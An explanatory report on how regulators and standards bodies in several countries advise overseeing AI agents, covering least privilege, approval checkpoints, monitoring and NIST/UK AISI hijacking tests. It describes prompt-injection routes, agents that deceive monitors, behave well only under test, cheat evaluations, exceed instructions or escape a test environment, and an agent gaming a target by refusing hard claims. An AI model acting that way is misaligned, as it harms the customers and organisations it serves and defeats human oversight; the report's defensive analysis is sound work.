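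The agencies recommend giving an agent only the resources, operations and time its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is finished. If the agent needs extra rights for part of a task, it should lose them as soon as that part is done. A central service should check each request when the agent makes it. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions, and any delegation to another agent should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

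Suppose the procurement agent has to pay a 900-euro invoice from a paper supplier. It could receive permission, for ten minutes, to read that supplier's contract and make one payment of up to 900 euros to the supplier's registered account. An attacker who took control of the agent during that time could only read that contract and pay the genuine supplier. With the access the agent has in the agencies' scenario, the attacker could change any contract and approve any payment.

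Someone still has to write the rules that turn "pay this invoice" into those permissions. If the agent says which permissions it needs, the central service must check them against something the agent can't alter, such as an approved purchase order. This is practical for invoices but much harder for an open-ended request like "sort out our supplier problems". The agencies do not explain how to set limits for such work, though their advice to choose well-defined tasks would avoid many of these cases.

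### A separate identity for each agent

The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with unique cryptographic keys or certificates that other systems can verify. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents and their roles, refuse access to any agent not on it, and regularly compare the register with the agents actually running. This comparison could also reveal some of the agents employees build for themselves, which were a concern for the AEPD, but it would be less likely to reveal one that uses an employee's own login.

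Separate identities also limit the damage from a stolen key. If ten agents share one key, an attacker who steals it can pose as any of them, and the organisation has to replace it for all ten.

These measures are good at stopping impostors but do little about a genuine agent that follows bad instructions. In the procurement scenario, the real agent makes the payments with valid credentials. The agencies also recommend that agents prove they are running unmodified code. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection would pass that test, because the attack changes the text the agent reads, not its code.

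Systems therefore also need to check who is asking the agent to act. The update agent had permission to change the firewall logs, but the employee did not. The agencies recommend checking a caller's identity against groups of users or agents, which could have blocked the request. IMDA's rule of thumb, that users cannot give an agent more access than they have themselves, would have had the same effect.

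### Starting with low-risk tasks and widening access

An organisation should begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and give the agent more access and autonomy in stages. Early on, the organisation can keep the agent in a sandbox or limit it to some of another system's functions. It should then evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to widen or withdraw access.

This approach depends on evaluations that the agencies themselves consider weak. They say that agents may behave differently when tested, and that test results can shift with small changes in wording and reflect only part of real working conditions. The agencies conclude that these limits make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

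To improve the tests, they suggest varying the agent's tools, access and level of autonomy, the timing of the test, and whether other agents are present. Testers can also collect several responses to the same prompt to see more of what the agent can do. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, should look for loopholes before the agent goes into use.

A good record at the first stage is useful but limited evidence that an agent is ready for the next. If an agent completes 300 similar, independent tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The next stage will also involve different tasks or wider access, so the earlier record may not apply. The agencies set no threshold for moving to the next stage. Adding one permission at a time would at least make it easier to tell which change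 caused a new problem.

### Monitoring, stopping and rolling back

The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's tool calls, memory, recorded reasoning and changes in permissions, as well as its inputs and outputs. Software can compare an agent's current goal with the approved one, and its stated intentions with its actions. Because a compromised agent may give false reports, the agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check those reports against system logs. They also advise running agents without write access to the logs, which could have protected the firewall logs whatever the employee asked for.

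The agencies acknowledge that an agent can work faster than people can monitor it, so some responses have to be automatic. Unusual behaviour can raise an alert, pause the agent or reduce its permissions. Limits on resource use can interrupt a task that runs too long. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should by default stop and refer it to a human reviewer.

The agencies also recommend "graceful degradation", where a system keeps some functions after others fail. This can be better than stopping everything. The procurement agent, for example, might lose the power to pay but continue to draft purchase orders. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act leaves open what a safe state is for an agent partway through a task. Graceful degradation partly answers that question, but developers still have to work out in advance which functions are safe to keep.

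Developers can roll back an agent by restoring an earlier version that behaved well, and operators can return it to a lower level of access. Neither step recovers money the agent has already paid. Undoing an agent's action depends on preparation, such as keeping backups, and on whether the people who received the money or data will return it. The agencies want developers to design for reversibility, and they rank it above efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature.

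### Which actions need human approval

The agencies' recommendations on approval appear in several parts of the guidance. Together they cover the following cases.

| Action or situation | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| High-impact actions or outputs | The agent should not proceed without prior human approval |
| Actions where an error would be costly, such as system resets, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records | Human review or an approval checkpoint |
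| Requests to delete logs or audit records | Hold the request until a person has reviewed and approved it |
| Decision-making steps in a workflow | Mandatory human approval, as one of several forms of human control |
| Moderate-stakes actions | Approval by several agents |
| High-stakes actions | Agreement among several agents, plus human approval |
| Uncertain situations | The agent stops and refers the matter to a human reviewer |

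System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They should classify the agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is sensible because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it, and a prompt injection could cause it to treat a transfer as routine. The last row of the table may still depend partly on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so it works better as an addition to a fixed list than as a replacement for one.

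The agencies do not define "high impact", and some of their examples would be unworkable if taken literally. If a person had to approve every transfer of data out of the network, an agent that checks 40 suppliers' websites would need at least 40 approvals. A person could instead approve a list of websites and review only requests to contact new ones. This would fit the agencies' general approach, since they recommend approved lists for tools.

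Approval by several agents could save reviewers a lot of work, but only if the agents do not all make the same mistake. Suppose each of three agents misses a harmful action one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand times, but the rate could be close to one in ten if they use the same model and read the same planted text. The agencies warn elsewhere that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. Using different models and separate sources of information would make the agents' agreement more reliable.

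The agencies recommend no measure specifically to protect human reviewers from overload. They set no limit on the number of requests, suggest no minimum time for a decision and do not describe what a request should contain. They also do not mention automation bias. Some of their other measures may reduce the load, such as using several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions and combining human review with automated log analysis. They advise operators to prioritize high-risk incidents, including cases where a reviewer has refused an action, which helps incident investigators but does not reduce the number of requests awaiting approval.

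The guidance recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get round human approval, but not whether a reviewer would notice a harmful request. An organisation could follow all the advice on checkpoints and still have a reviewer who approves everything. IMDA addressed part of this problem 19 days later, in version 1.5 of its framework, with its advice on the content of requests and on measuring override rates and response times.

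### Doing without an agent

The six agencies say that organisations should, where possible, consider "a full spectrum of solutions" for repetitive tasks. These include reducing or dropping low-value processes, which may carry less risk than using an agent. IMDA also says that a fixed program suits some tasks better than an agent, but the six agencies go further by asking whether the task is necessary.

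Suppose a department wants an agent to collect sales figures from five systems every Monday and email a summary to 30 managers. The agent would need access to all five systems and the ability to send email. If only two managers read the summary, they could look up the figures themselves and the department could drop the report. If the managers need it, an ordinary script could copy the same fields each week. A script can fail too, but it won't follow an instruction planted in a sales record to email the customer list to a stranger.

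This advice leaves fairly few uses for agents. The agencies say agents can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks", which ordinary software also tends to handle well. Yet they also say agents differ from earlier language-model systems partly because they can pursue goals nobody has fully specified. The best candidates may be low-risk jobs with varied input, such as sorting messages that customers write in their own words. Even there, a language model that can only assign each message to a category, and can't answer or delete anything, may be enough.

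The agencies do not explain how to compare the alternatives or ask organisations to record why they chose an agent. A useful comparison would include the time people spend supervising the agent. An agent that saves ten hours a week but needs eight hours of review may be a poor replacement for a script that saves seven hours and needs one hour of review.

### Singapore's security addendum

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published its first text on securing agents before the six agencies did. Josephine Teo announced the draft addendum at Singapore International Cyber Week on 22 October 2025, three months before IMDA launched its framework (CSA Singapore, *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI*, 2025).

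The final version came out on 17 June 2026, according to CSA Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026). It supplements the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems and a companion guide of measures that system owners "may consider". The guidance is practical and not legally binding.

The addendum has two main parts. One helps system owners identify and assess risks based on what an agent can do, for example by mapping its workflow to find points an attacker could exploit. The other sets out controls for each stage of development. CSA illustrates both with coding assistants, automated client onboarding and automated fraud detection, which operate at different levels of autonomy.

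A map is useful for a task like client onboarding. Suppose a bank's agent opens accounts for business customers. It reads the documents a customer uploads, looks up the company's owners in an outside register, applies the bank's rules, creates the account and emails the customer. For each step, the bank would note where the information comes from, which systems the agent can reach and what it can change.

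The map would show that the uploaded documents are an obvious way in for an attacker, who could hide an instruction to skip the ownership check in one of them. The harm would occur three steps later, when the agent creates the account. The bank could block the attack early by passing on only fixed fields, such as the company's name and registration number, so that no other text reaches the later steps. It could also use separate software to prevent account creation unless the register has returned a result. An extra check on the final email would come too late because the account would already exist.

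The AEPD's Rule of 2 would also flag this agent because it combines untrusted input, sensitive access and the power to act. A workflow map also shows where each property occurs, which helps the bank decide where to put a control or a human reviewer.

Mapping works best when the workflow is fixed. An agent that can use ten tools in any order, with repeats, has 1,000 possible three-step sequences, which is too many to draw. The bank could instead map the connections between tools to see which ones can receive text from outsiders and whether any route leads from those to a tool that can change an account. If it can't rule out such a route, it has good reason to remove a tool or require approval before the last step.

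CSA consulted the public until 31 December 2025. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore responded the day before the deadline, in its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025). On its page for the June version, CSA thanks partners in industry, government and other countries, but does not list what changed after the consultation or say which suggestions it accepted. The page still describes the addendum as released for consultation, though the consultation had closed almost six months earlier.

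### Oversight as containment

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a compromised agent as a possible insider threat, like an employee who misuses legitimate access. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to limit in advance the damage they could cause. CSA has a similar concern when it looks for points that an attacker could exploit. On this view, human oversight is one of several safeguards around an agent that an attacker may already control.

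Containment doesn't require anyone to know why an agent is misbehaving. A 900-euro payment limit applies whether the agent has read a planted instruction, misunderstood an invoice or deceived its operator. The limit also holds if a tired reviewer approves a bad request, so the reviewer doesn't have to catch everything.

Containment is much less useful when an agent harms people while staying within its permissions. A recruitment agent could have its own identity, narrow access and complete logs, and still reject good applicants for bad reasons. The six agencies ask operators to look for signs of bias and to confirm important outputs against several sources, but they do not discuss how a rejected applicant would learn about the decision or challenge it. Most of the losses in their scenarios are to the organisation's own money, records and systems.

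They also say little about the people who carry out the oversight. They recommend improving AI literacy across the organisation and clearly assigning responsibility for errors, but they set no criteria for reviewers comparable to the AEPD's. Without such criteria, assigning responsibility may only establish whom to blame for errors.

Security and privacy can also conflict. The six agencies recommend unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents, which would help an investigator trace a planted instruction from one agent to the next. The AEPD's separate logs for each purpose protect privacy better, but an investigator would need permission to open several of them during an attack. The organisation should therefore decide beforehand who can give that permission at short notice.

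## The US standards programme for AI agents

The six cyber agencies want each agent to have an identity that other systems can verify, which requires technical standards for checking it. In the United States, much of the work on these standards falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

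NIST's texts on agents are voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST frameworks still often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect, especially in finance. A company that sells agents to banks may therefore find NIST's recommendations in its contracts.

By December 2026, NIST's main finished guidance on AI agents was a set of ten practices from October, aimed chiefly at organisations that train and test agents. Most of its other work on agents consisted of test results, questions, drafts and plans.

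### Questions about agent security

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) came out on 8 January and invited comments until 9 March. It covers agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system, but not ordinary chatbots.

NIST distinguishes three kinds of risk that come from the model inside an agent. First, an attacker may plant malicious material in the data the model learns from or reads. Second, someone may have built a backdoor into the model. Third, a model that nobody has tampered with may still cause harm, for instance by following its instructions literally in a way its operator never wanted.

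NIST lists approvals for consequential actions and limits on network access among possible human controls. It also asks how far organisations can already undo an agent's unwanted actions, and whether monitoring agents raises legal or privacy problems. NIST told respondents to prioritise these questions, among others, if they had little time, but it makes no recommendations in them.

Some respondents wanted NIST to look beyond conventional security. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, raised the issue of human control over agents and argued that addressing such issues would make people and businesses more willing to use agents. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, warned that agents could lead to a loss of control. It called for faster research on scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers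 did not intend, and on models that recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only during tests, its supervisors may trust it too much.

A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, focused more on infrastructure. It said that identity and access systems cannot yet give answers as detailed as people and agents expect. All three organisations have a particular interest in the subject, so their views may not be typical of the responses.

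The trade outlet MeriTalk described the request as part of a Trump administration push to move NIST's AI work from existential risk towards security practices and measurement. The shift was incomplete, since the request still covers models that pursue misaligned goals.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched a programme to coordinate this work. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives mainly economic reasons for it. NIST argues that agents are useful only if they can work with outside systems and an organisation's own data, and that fewer organisations will adopt them if people don't trust them or if each supplier's agents work only with its own products.

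The initiative has three strands, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out briefly:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also wants the United States to lead on agents in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST works with developers to remove barriers to protocols that let agents and tools from different suppliers work together. The National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects in this area.
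- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that can inform protocols and help customers compare products.

None of the strands deals specifically with human oversight. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to adoption. Pillsbury says the sessions would cover finance, health care and education.

### Tests of agent hijacking

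NIST had been testing agents for more than a year before the initiative began. It published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* on 17 January 2025 and updated it that December. Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection.

The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. In each scenario, an agent received a legitimate task and came across malicious instructions while doing it. The agent counted as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task. The agents ran on Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted hijacking in AgentDojo.

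NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model. They designed the attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

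The 81 per cent figure comes from attacks designed for one model, which is now two years old, so it is a poor guide to how often attackers hijack current agents in real use. It is better evidence that even when an agent resists every known attack, its supplier has learned little about how it would fare against an attacker who studies it first.

NIST also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The average attack success rate was 57 per cent on a single attempt and 80 per cent after 25 attempts at each attack. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the 80 per cent rate suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently.

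The average also combines harmless and serious outcomes. One task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete the user's files. The theft succeeded less often, but NIST says organisations should still take it seriously because the damage would be much greater. Separate results for each kind of action are more useful than one overall score to a deployer choosing where to put approval checkpoints.

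About a year after the first tests, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a much larger exercise. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, and NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers analysed the data. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

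That is an average of more than 19,000 attempts per model, so a model that failed once could still have a very low failure rate. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. A company that switches to a newer, more capable model should therefore test its security again. Attacks that beat resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. Some attacks worked across many models and settings.

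Both exercises measured how models respond to attacks, but not how often a person at an approval checkpoint would notice that an agent had been hijacked. Tests of the agents themselves can also be unreliable, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a separate write-up on how models cheat in evaluations.

### How an agent proves who it is acting for

The most developed of NIST's unfinished projects concerns agent identity. It belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, dated 5 February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations should identify agents, check their credentials, decide what they may do and record their actions.

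NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people already commonly share their credentials with agents. Suppose an accounts clerk wants the procurement agent from the six agencies' scenario to pay a 900-euro invoice. The quickest method is to give it her password, but the agent can then do anything she can, perhaps for months, and the payment system records that she made the payment.

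Under the approach NIST favours, the agent has its own identity. When the clerk delegates the payment, an authorisation service issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that states what the agent may do and for whom. The payment system checks the token and records that the agent acted on the clerk's behalf. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second agent should receive only the authority it needs for that part.

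Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for issuing such tokens, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. SPIFFE gives software a cryptographic identity. Standards for passing limited authority along a chain of agents are less mature.

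Booth and colleagues restrict the first stage of the project to agents inside an organisation, which has more control over them and the systems they use, and leave agents from untrusted outsiders for later. This is practical but postpones some of the hardest cases. An online shop, for example, may be unable to tell whether a customer or her agent is placing an order if the agent uses her password.

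### Why NIST starts with identity

Identity is a sensible starting point for a standards body because different systems can check a digital signature in the same way. A technical standard for how carefully a person reads an approval request would be much harder to write. NIST can also build on decades of work on identity and access, and it argues that many problems with agents are old ones on a larger scale. Measurement also suits a standards body because a shared test lets buyers compare products.

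Human oversight also depends on identity. If a clerk and an AI agent share a login, the records don't show whether the clerk approved a payment or the agent made it alone. Booth and colleagues ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's so that human approvals work. They also want non-repudiation, which means records reliable enough that someone who authorised an action can't credibly deny it later.

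Even a perfect record could show when a clerk approved a payment without showing whether she had read the invoice. The concept paper sets no criteria for a reviewer's training, time or authority to refuse. It asks how to apply least privilege to unpredictable work, a question the six agencies left largely unresolved.

Readers commenting on the August post raised the related objection that an agent may have a valid identity and permissions at every step, yet change tools or delegate work until the result is no longer what the person intended. For example, the clerk might ask the agent to settle a supplier's account, and the agent might also pay a disputed invoice. Narrower tokens would help only if someone had thought to exclude disputed invoices.

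### When people approve too much

NIST's clearest advice on human approval, in its August post, is mostly a warning that people who must approve every request for new data or tools are likely to start approving requests without paying attention. NIST calls this "consent fatigue", and IMDA warned about the same problem.

NIST compares this with a known attack on login systems, in which an attacker who has someone's password triggers repeated login notifications until the victim approves one to make them stop. People using an agent can develop the same habit without an attacker. NIST argues that careless approvals undermine the accountability they were supposed to provide, because the record names a person who never really made a decision.

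Agents can also ask people for more information about a task. This may keep the work on track, but an agent could use the same feature to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. The Model Context Protocol warns developers not to request sensitive information this way.

NIST acknowledges that there may be no standards for these problems. It points to "flight plans", which let a person approve an agent's planned actions in advance, as one way to reduce the number of approval requests. A plan is easier to review than 30 separate prompts, but the system would still need to stop the agent if it deviated from the plan.

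The identity project was still under way in late 2026. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) said the concept paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. Two weeks earlier, NIST staff had continued the series with a post on designing identity systems for agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project's main product is supposed to be a practice guide with working examples, but in August NIST was still describing its publications as plans.

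### Draft controls and terminology

NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. In August 2025 it proposed a series of "overlays" that would select and adapt controls from the catalogue for particular uses of AI, including single agents and systems of several agents. An overlay could turn a broad principle such as least privilege into specific controls that an auditor can check, but the 2025 text was only a proposal and had no legal force.

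*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft dated 9 November 2026 (Hamin, 2026), sets out common terms for attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce the harm. It covers machine learning generally and is meant to inform later standards and guides.

### Guidance for agents that exceed their instructions

NIST's finished guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published with NSA and CISA, deals with agents that break their operator's rules without an attacker telling them to. Version 1.0 came out in October, and the practices are voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called them the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for testing AI models.

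The definition of a "super intelligence agent" closely follows NIST's January definition of an AI agent system, so the term "super intelligence" is less of a change than it sounds. CAISI has also adopted the term and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The three agencies define a control incident as a case where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. If an agent testing one server breaks into another without being instructed to, that is a control incident. If a prompt injection causes the break-in, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. A case that could foreseeably have become a control incident is a near-miss.

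The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Some are familiar, such as least privilege and a quick way to shut an agent down. The agencies also advise developers to restrict agents' network connections to an approved list where possible, limit communication between agents, secure the monitoring systems, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security weaknesses. After an incident, they recommend that developers check and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume, and notify the government and affected parties.

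The guidance is mainly for organisations whose agents work on long tasks with limited human supervision, though it may also apply to deployers. Under it, people mostly prepare for and respond to incidents, and approve few individual actions. They write a policy that sets out the response to each scenario, with automated enforcement, and they hold drills. A small company that buys an agent could use much of this advice, such as limiting access and practising a shutdown, but it would usually have to rely on the supplier to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere.

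The agencies ask each organisation to score the severity of its own incidents, and they name severity scores as an area for future work. For now, two companies could rate the same incident differently, which would make it hard to compare their safety records.

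## Guidance from financial and consumer regulators

Supervisors can inspect banks and insurers, order changes and fine them, and any business that sells to the public must follow consumer law. Regulators in these fields have written few new rules for AI agents. They mostly explain how a firm's existing duties apply when it lets an agent deal with its customers or sells agents to them.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

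The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies. Its consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 10 June, recommended 12 practices to financial institutions. The final version followed on 15 October. The FSB's decisions create no legal rights or duties. The FSB calls the practices a menu and says it does not intend them as an international standard.

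The practices apply to every kind of AI, from credit-scoring models to agents. The table applies them to a hypothetical bank whose agent handles disputed card payments. The agent reads a customer's complaint, checks the transaction, decides whether to give a refund and, if so, pays it.

| Subject of the practice | What it could mean for the disputes agent |
|---|---|
| Direction from the board and senior management | The board decides whether agents may pay refunds at all |
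| Policies and processes for AI risk | The bank reviews the agent before launch and at set times afterwards |
| Clear responsibilities | A named manager answers for the agent's refunds |
| Learning and adaptation | Disputes staff learn how the agent tends to fail |
| Assessment of materiality and risk | The bank estimates the harm from wrong refunds and wrong refusals |
| Selection of the AI | The bank considers whether a simpler system would do the job |
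| Data governance | The bank checks that the transaction records are accurate and secure |
| Explainability | Staff can find out why the agent refused a refund, or the bank adds other controls |
| Performance | The bank tests the agent and keeps measuring its errors |
| Human oversight | Staff approve some decisions and can stop the agent |
| Cyber and technology risk | The bank rehearses an attack that uses a forged receipt |
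| Outside suppliers | The bank plans for the day the model's supplier goes offline |

The FSB expects more from large, complex and highly connected institutions, and from those that use AI in critical functions. A small firm may follow only the practices relevant to it, or adapt them. That is reasonable, but the agent's access probably matters more than the size of the firm, because a payment company with 20 employees can lose much of its customers' money if its agent can reach all of it.

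According to the FSB, banks are quickly adding AI to operations and risk management, but they remain more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing work, partly because they find the results hard to explain. By that account, the disputes agent would be a fairly bold use of AI.

### Approval triggers

The June draft identified six forms of human oversight. According to Freshfields, they range from a person approving every decision, to AI assisting people, to people handling only the exceptions, to high-level human command. They also include a kill switch and "contest" mechanisms, which let people appeal against a result or seek redress. The draft also described extra steps that some institutions already take for agents. They give each agent its own identifier, require a person's approval before it deals with outside systems, and control the transactions it can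 carry out, especially with customers' funds.

The final text is stricter. The FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report. The FSB attributed the change to responses to its draft, growing interest in agents among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Policymakers had also become more worried over the summer after incidents such as an OpenAI agent's escape from a test environment in July.

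Each trigger creates an approval checkpoint. The bank might require approval for any refund above £200. This is easy to enforce, but a fraudster could submit 50 claims of £190 and collect £9,500 without needing approval. The bank would also need a trigger based on the total paid to one person or account, and perhaps another for a sudden rise in similar claims.

A limit on refunds mainly protects the bank. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, no money leaves the bank, so a payment-based trigger for human review won't apply. Yet a customer who has lost her rent money may suffer more from that refusal than the bank would from ten mistaken refunds. "Risk-based" should therefore include the risk to customers. The bank could require a person to approve refusals of claims above a certain amount, or refusals that affect a customer in financial difficulty.

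An appeals process helps with the remaining refusals, but only if customers know they can appeal and have the energy to do it. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the agent is deciding well.

### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

In its June draft, the FSB recommended that financial institutions treat AI as "synthetic employees", but it removed this advice from the final text. The FSB instead advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports.

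The comparison between agents and staff probably appealed to the FSB because banks already know how to manage staff. They use job descriptions, access rights, line managers and performance reviews, and most of these have a useful equivalent for an agent. An identifier for each agent works like a staff number.

But managers also rely on many expectations they never write down. If a manager tells a new clerk to halve the number of open disputes by Friday, the clerk will understand that she still has to investigate them. An agent with the same goal might meet it by refusing all the difficult claims, or by closing any dispute where the customer takes more than a day to reply. A manager who thinks of the agent as a colleague may not anticipate this, because a sensible colleague wouldn't do it.

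A person's record also predicts future work better than an agent's does. A clerk who has settled 300 complicated disputes can almost certainly handle a simple one that arrives in an unusual format, but an agent with the same record may not. At a bank, 200 copies of one agent may all make the same mistake at the same time, while 200 clerks would make somewhat different mistakes.

To influence an agent reliably, a bank has to change the agent's instructions, model or permissions, and then test whether the change worked. Managers can warn, retrain or dismiss an employee, who usually cares about keeping her job and her reputation, but these measures don't reliably influence an agent.

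Even without the comparison to staff, the bank should still limit the agent's access and name someone who is responsible for it. It also needs controls that would be excessive for a trusted employee, such as a hard limit on how many refunds the agent can pay in an hour.

### AI that helps to supervise AI

The FSB accepts that AI can be used in supervision. The range of human oversight that Freshfields describes includes AI-assisted arrangements, and the FSB recommends using AI tools, where appropriate, to manage cyber and technology risks. The FSB also says institutions may need to consider the risk of not adopting AI, because without it they could be less able to monitor problems such as financial fraud.

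A second model could, for example, screen the disputes agent's decisions and refer doubtful ones to staff. If 20 of the agent's 2,000 daily decisions are wrong and the second model catches 90 per cent of the errors, staff will see 18 of them and miss two.

To confirm the 90 per cent figure, staff would also have to check a random sample of the decisions that the second model passed, and repeat the check whenever either model changed. The FSB's practice of clear responsibilities also applies here, since someone has to be answerable for the monitoring model as well as the agent.

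### The objection to prescriptive rules

Financial firms have objected to prescriptive rules for AI. Requiring a person to approve every payment, for example, would be excessive for an agent that moves money between a company's own accounts, and might be too weak for one that also writes the explanation the approver reads. Detailed rules also go out of date, and large banks would have to reconcile different rules in each country where they operate.

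The FSB had invited comments on whether its practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI, and whether they struck the right balance between the risks of all AI and those of new forms such as agents. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership on the subject (GFMA, 2026).

The objection has some force against detailed international rules, but the FSB's June draft already ruled out a prescriptive approach and said it did not mean to influence which AI technologies firms chose. The FSB's approach seems more likely to be too loose. A bank can claim that almost any arrangement is "appropriate and effective" oversight, and a supervisor will find it hard to disagree until something goes wrong.

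The October text is a reasonable compromise because it calls for clear triggers but lets firms set them. A supervisor can then ask to see a bank's triggers, the reasons for them and a record of how often they applied, without having to decide whether £200 is the right refund limit. The final text kept the total at 12 practices that, in Hodge's (2026) words, firms "should consider" (*Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*).

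### Singapore's financial regulator and an industry paper

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's financial institutions, issued guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS may consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. Banks in Singapore therefore have a stronger reason to follow these guidelines than to follow the voluntary framework from IMDA, which does not supervise banks.

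MAS covers agents and generative AI in its general guidelines on AI, which it released in draft for consultation in November 2025. In the draft, it asked institutions to keep an inventory of their AI and to assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it.

Reliance is the factor that changes most when a bank moves from a decision-support tool to an agent. The disputes agent might use the same model that previously advised the bank's clerks, and a wrong refund would cost the same. But the clerks made the final decision, whereas the bank now relies on the model's answer unless a trigger applies, and an assessment of the model alone would miss this change.

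Ho Hern Shin, a senior MAS official, led the FSB's work on AI, according to the address on the GFMA letter. MAS and the FSB therefore did not develop their approaches in isolation, and similarities between their texts are limited evidence that different regulators have reached the same conclusions.

The financial industry has also written a paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. It is not regulatory guidance, so a bank that follows it can't be sure of satisfying MAS or any other supervisor. "Runtime" is when software is in use, rather than being built or tested. A runtime safeguard for the disputes agent could be separate software that checks each refund against the original payment just before the money leaves. This check would apply to every refund, including those from kinds of request that nobody thought to test.

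### Four UK regulators on personal agents

A personal AI agent works for a consumer and might compare energy tariffs, buy concert tickets or move money between accounts. Several UK regulators help supervise such products, and four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

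In March 2026 the DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a discussion paper meant to encourage debate. It describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on a user's behalf. On 30 October the regulators issued a more definite joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal agents and what each regulator is doing about them. The statement is not a new law, but the laws it refers to are binding.

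The shared rule is that a firm's duties stay the same however independently its agent acts. The ICO had already said that autonomy does not excuse poor compliance with data-protection law, and the CMA takes the same view of consumer law. This is the only workable starting point, because if more autonomy meant less responsibility, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

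The four regulators wrote on 16 November to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the minister for AI (DRCF, 2026). They reported on this work and set out what they expect of firms that launch personal agents. They also complained that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open", in a passage quoted by Loosemore (2026) in *Latest Agentic Score*.

Loosemore, who writes about digital government, thinks the regulators are ahead of the government on AI agents. The regulators are concerned with consumers, but people will also use agents to deal with public services, and to his knowledge no senior figure in government has published a position on that. His concern is reasonable, because a mistake with a public service can be more serious than ordering the wrong sofa, which a shopper can usually return. Someone whose agent enters the wrong income on a benefits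 claim could lose money she needs or be accused of fraud.

### What the CMA expects of businesses that use agents

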